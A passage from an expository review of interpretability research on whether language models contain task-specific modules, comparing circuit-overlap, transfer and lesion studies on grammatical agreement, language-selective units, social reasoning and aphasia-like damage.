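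Overlap and transfer can give different results because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 10, an overlap of about 5%. If those 10 carry half the signal for both tasks, each circuit may perform the other's task fairly well. If the circuits instead share 90 minor connections but not the one that brings in the subject of the sentence, overlap is high but transfer may fail. Transfer is therefore a better test of whether a circuit can perform another task, although it also favors larger circuits.

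The transfer was still weak, since a faithfulness of 0.11 means a circuit typically recovered about a tenth of another form task's performance. The result is evidence that these tasks have something in common, but not that one mechanism performs them all.

A circuit is also sufficient only in a narrow sense, because the connections outside it still carry normal signals from a second prompt that differs from the first in one or two words. Those connections can supply anything the two prompts share. Like Han and colleagues' lesions, this method can't reveal general mechanisms that work identically on both prompts.

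### Why the two studies disagree

The figures for language disagree less about how much language tasks have in common than about how much they share with everything else.

| | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions | Five, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, without that training |
| Tasks | 46 in four domains | Ten in two groups, plus a few variants |
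| Components in the main analysis | Hidden units of feed-forward layers | Connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers |
| How many they select | The top 0.1% | Enough to reach 85% faithfulness |
| Overlap among language tasks | 9.9% | 15% |
| Overlap of language tasks with others | 1.0% | 11% |

The number of components selected probably explains much of the difference. When Han and colleagues selected 5% of units, their average overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found for form tasks. The match may be partly a coincidence, since Han and colleagues measured units and Hanna and colleagues measured connections. But a method that has to reproduce 85% of performance will include many weaker components, which Han and colleagues found to be less specific.

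The results also depend on the kind of component studied. Hanna and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as a single component and found that every circuit included all of these layers, which they call a "backbone". Han and colleagues looked inside the layers and found that different domains mostly used different hidden units in the same layers. These findings can both be true, because two tasks may need the same layer but different units within it. But this can't fully explain the difference between them, because the median overlap only fell from 11% to 10% when Hanna and colleagues excluded the connections common to all circuits.

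Hanna and colleagues also repeated their analysis with what they call neurons, meaning the numbers in each component's output. Each number in a feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of all the layer's hidden units. If arithmetic and grammar use different hidden units that add to the same output number, Han and colleagues would count the units as separate, while Hanna and colleagues would count the output as shared. Circuits made of these output numbers were also large, closer to the 25% of the model typical of circuits made of whole components than to the 1–3% typical of circuits made of connections.

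Attention heads, which Han and colleagues did not include, could produce a difference in the other direction, where two tasks share hidden units but have largely separate circuits. For example, making a verb agree with a distant subject and choosing "herself" for Katherine may require attention heads to fetch information from different places, through different connections, before similar feed-forward units adjust the ending.

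It is less clear whether model size matters. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap did not rise steadily with size among Han and colleagues' six models. It was 3.5 in the models with 24 billion and 70 billion parameters, and highest, at 5.9, in a model with 32 billion. Training to follow instructions could also contribute. Running both analyses on the same model, with the same tasks and several set sizes, would separate these explanations.

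### Grammatical agreement as a smaller module

Han and colleagues may have found a language domain because of the tasks they chose. Five of their eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "those". The results might therefore come from units that handle agreement rather than from a general language module.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested 67 English grammatical phenomena, which linguists had grouped into 12 categories. For each phenomenon, they used a localizer that contrasts grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones to select the 1% of units that responded most differently. They measured overlap as the share of one set of units that also appears in another, so two sets would overlap by 1% by chance. This measure gives higher percentages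 than Han and colleagues' measure would for the same sets.

Overlap averaged 69% among phenomena in which a noun agrees with a word such as "these", 40% among kinds of subject–verb agreement and 23% among phenomena in which a pronoun agrees with an earlier noun. These three categories overlapped 15–23% with other agreement categories and 6–8% with phenomena that do not involve agreement. Several other traditional categories, such as irregular forms and quantifiers, had little overlap even among their own members. None of the seven models had a unit that was in all 67 sets.

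On the same measure, the overlap among Han and colleagues' language tasks is about 18%, within the range that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between different kinds of agreement. This fits the idea that agreement accounts for much of the language domain. A direct test would be to lesion agreement units and see whether models still correctly judge sentences with other kinds of errors, such as wrong word order.

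The lesions in the agreement study did not test this. The researchers used half the sentence pairs for a phenomenon to choose units, set those units to zero, and tested the same phenomenon on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed the same number of random units. Lesions of 0.5% and 5% of units also did more harm than random ones, as did a lesion that set units to average values instead of zero. But the loss varied between models, from 20.91 points in a Gemma model to 0.76 in a DeepSeek model. Across phenomena, how consistently the localizer chose the same units did not predict how much damage the lesion did.

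Some of the shared units may also respond to odd sentences of any kind. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking the grammar. The units that responded to these changes overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, only slightly below the lowest overlap between agreement categories and above the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. So agreement units overlap more with one another than with the control units, though sometimes only slightly.

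### Language-selective units and other languages

In *The LLM Language Network*, Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a broader localizer that contrasted sentences with lists of invented words. They reported that zeroing the units whose responses to the two differed most harmed language tasks more than zeroing the same number of other units. Their results for reasoning were less consistent.

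Hanna and colleagues think the language result could come from general damage to the model. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model's output. If the localizer picks such units, setting them to zero would harm language along with everything else. The control in the agreement study partly addresses this. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups, the localizer selected almost entirely different units from two halves of the data (an overlap of 1.03%, about what chance would give). Large activations alone are therefore not enough for this kind of localizer to choose a unit repeatedly. But a unit that responds to sentences could also have unusually large activations, and zeroing it would still do general damage. Researchers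 could check for this by measuring the loss on tasks with little language in them, such as arithmetic in digits, and by repeating the lesion with average values instead of zeros.

According to Hanna and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a "core linguistic region" of weights whose removal impairs a model in many languages, but did not check whether the model's other abilities survived. The region could therefore be important for everything the model does.

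Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that some pairs of languages share more agreement units than others. In a Gemma model that handles more than 140 languages, agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10%, while those for Chinese and English overlapped by 2.2%, barely above chance. The comparison with Chinese is loose, because agreement there mostly means matching a noun with the right counting word. A fairer comparison used only number agreement between subject and verb. Overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for Tamil and Breton, and among 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, it tended to be higher between languages with more similar grammars.

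A fixed core for subject–verb agreement should have appeared in every pair. The model may still have a shared core for something more basic, such as combining words into phrases. It may also represent "plural" with the same direction in many languages while the units that respond most strongly differ. The localizer measures only single units, so it can't detect a shared direction.

### Reasoning about minds and implied meaning

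Understanding irony, hints and polite refusals usually requires some idea of what the speaker thinks. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models use the same units for these pragmatic tasks and for reasoning about beliefs and feelings. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task was correlated (r = 0.68). This is only weak evidence for shared units, since larger models tend to do better on both.

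Tsvilodub and colleagues lesioned 20 models. An earlier attempt to find units for beliefs had used only ten pairs of stories, so they generated 1,400 new stories and questions based on material from brain-imaging experiments. One set contrasted stories in which someone holds a false belief with stories about an outdated timetable or photograph. Another used economic games and asked either what a player believed or how much money the player would receive. They selected up to 1% of units with each of eight localizers and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units from those that differed least between the two conditions.

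The lesions impaired both reasoning about minds and pragmatic tasks, as the researchers had predicted for shared units. But about three quarters of each effect also appeared after the control lesion. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimated loss was 0.25 for tasks about minds, of which 0.06 was specific to the selected units, and 0.30 for pragmatic tasks, of which 0.07 was specific. Both differences from the control were credibly above zero, but small.

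The results do not show that the shared units are specifically social. The loss on pragmatic tasks was not credibly larger than the loss on two general language tests. Lesions to the units chosen with the false-belief and game stories also impaired entity tracking, the ability to track which object is in which box. A false-belief story requires the same skill, because the model has to track where the keys were and where they are now. Researchers who tested only social tasks could easily have mistaken a tracking mechanism for a social one, as with the microprocessor's Donkey Kong transistor.

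The excess over the control came mainly from the false-belief and game localizers. The localizer based on communicative intentions ought to be closest to pragmatics, but it did not have the predicted effect, which the researchers call puzzling. They selected only units for reasoning about minds. Lesioning units selected for pragmatic tasks and then testing reasoning about minds would show whether the dependence is mutual.

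Han and colleagues also got their weakest lesion results on social reasoning. The two studies chose units in different ways but found similar results, so a poor localizer alone is less likely to be the cause. Social reasoning may depend more than arithmetic or grammatical agreement does on components that also serve other tasks.

### Damage that resembles aphasia

Researchers can also compare lesions by the kinds of error they produce. Damage to the brain's language regions can severely impair speech and comprehension while leaving people able to solve logical problems. Han and colleagues looked for a similar split in Qwen's free-form answers. They asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, before and after zeroing the top 5% of units for language or for physical reasoning.

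After the language lesion, the model still concluded correctly that the heated band would pull back less strongly and not return fully to its original length, but it made errors in grammar and word forms. After the physical lesion, its sentences were grammatical, but some of its conclusions were wrong. This looks like a double dissociation between fluency and knowledge, though it rests on a single question put to one model, and lesioning 5% of units can impair other domains considerably. To confirm it, raters who did not know which lesion the model had received would need to score many such answers, along with answers after random lesions that did equal damage overall.

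Comparisons between lesions should also control for the type of component. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, lesions to attention and to feed-forward layers produced symptoms at similar rates but in different mixtures. Two lesions could therefore cause different symptoms because one fell mainly on attention and the other on feed-forward layers, even if neither targeted a particular ability. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only feed-forward units. But their language units were more common in early layers than the others, so random lesions should also match the targeted lesions' distribution across layers.

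### Units, directions and whole circuits

The evidence for modules is strongest at the level of individual units. In large models, small sets of hidden units influence answers in one domain much more than in others. The separation is clearest for formal reasoning and for the language tasks, which mostly test grammatical agreement. It is less clear for physical reasoning and doubtful for social reasoning. These units meet only part of the definition of a module, because the model can still do most of a domain's tasks when that domain's units carry no useful information.

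None of these studies removed directions, so they don't show whether the domains use separate ones. Domains that use separate units can still share a direction. For example, one hidden unit might detect plural subjects and another might detect that a sum has more than one term, while both add the same pattern to the layer's output. Later layers receive only the total, so the pattern would affect them in the same way whichever unit produced it. Each unit would be specific to one domain, but the direction they write to would serve both. It is also possible for two domains to use all the same units but write to perpendicular directions. A researcher could test for separate directions by finding the one that distinguishes singular from plural, removing it, and measuring how much performance drops on agreement, on other grammar and on arithmetic. These drops could then be compared with those caused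 by removing other directions that carry as much activity.

The results suggest that whole circuits are partly shared between tasks. Two grammatical tasks typically use mostly different connections, but the circuit for one can perform the other to a small degree, and can barely recall facts or track objects. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues examined passed through all the feed-forward layers. Lesioning an entire layer could therefore impair language and reasoning together, even if lesioning selected units within that layer impairs them separately.
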